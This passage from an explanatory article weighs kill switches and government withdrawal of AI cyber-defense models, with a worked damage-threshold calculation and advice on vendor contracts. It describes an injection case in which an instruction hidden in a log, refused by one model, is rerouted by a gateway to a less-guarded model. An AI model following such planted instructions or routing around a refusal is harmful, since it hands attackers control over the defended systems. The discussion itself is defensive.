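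Running its own model and harness would also give a company a better kill switch, because its staff could cut the power or the network without the vendor. But this is expensive and needs specialists most security teams don't have. Rerouting refused requests is cheaper, but if an attacker hides an instruction in a log and the first model correctly refuses to follow it, the gateway would pass the same instruction to a model with fewer safeguards. That second model should therefore have no tools that can change anything. Cisco also sells security products, so it has an interest in arguing for fewer restrictions on defenders.

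The harm from withdrawing a model depends heavily on what customers have to fall back on, as the figures from the earlier ransomware example show. A faulty defender does 10 units of damage a minute, and an attack that nobody resists does 40. Suppose 1% of the companies that use a model are under attack on an ordinary night. Withdrawing the model then does an average of 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 units of damage per company per minute. If a share f of the defenders are faulty, leaving the model on does an average of 10f units, so withdrawal does less harm only if f is above 4%.

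If every company had fixed rules that blocked 80% of the spread, the threshold would fall to 0.8%. News of a withdrawal might also attract attackers. If they struck 5% of the companies, the threshold would rise to 20% without fixed rules and 4% with them. These figures leave out harm to third parties, and counting it would favour withdrawal. The numbers still suggest that a government could use such a power more safely if customers had their own fallback, and that it should check whether they do before giving an order.

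The two powers are compatible if each is limited. A developer or government could withdraw a model that is causing serious harm. The operator would decide which other protections run in that model's place and could stop its own defender at any time. Neither should be able to force the other to keep a defender running.

Companies can arrange much of this by contract, without waiting for legislation. Bhargava says some already ask AI vendors for kill-switch clauses. A defender's contract could also require the vendor to give as much notice of a withdrawal as the law allows, and to get the customer's agreement before another model takes over. It should also ensure that staff can still release isolated machines when the model is gone, since that task doesn't need AI.
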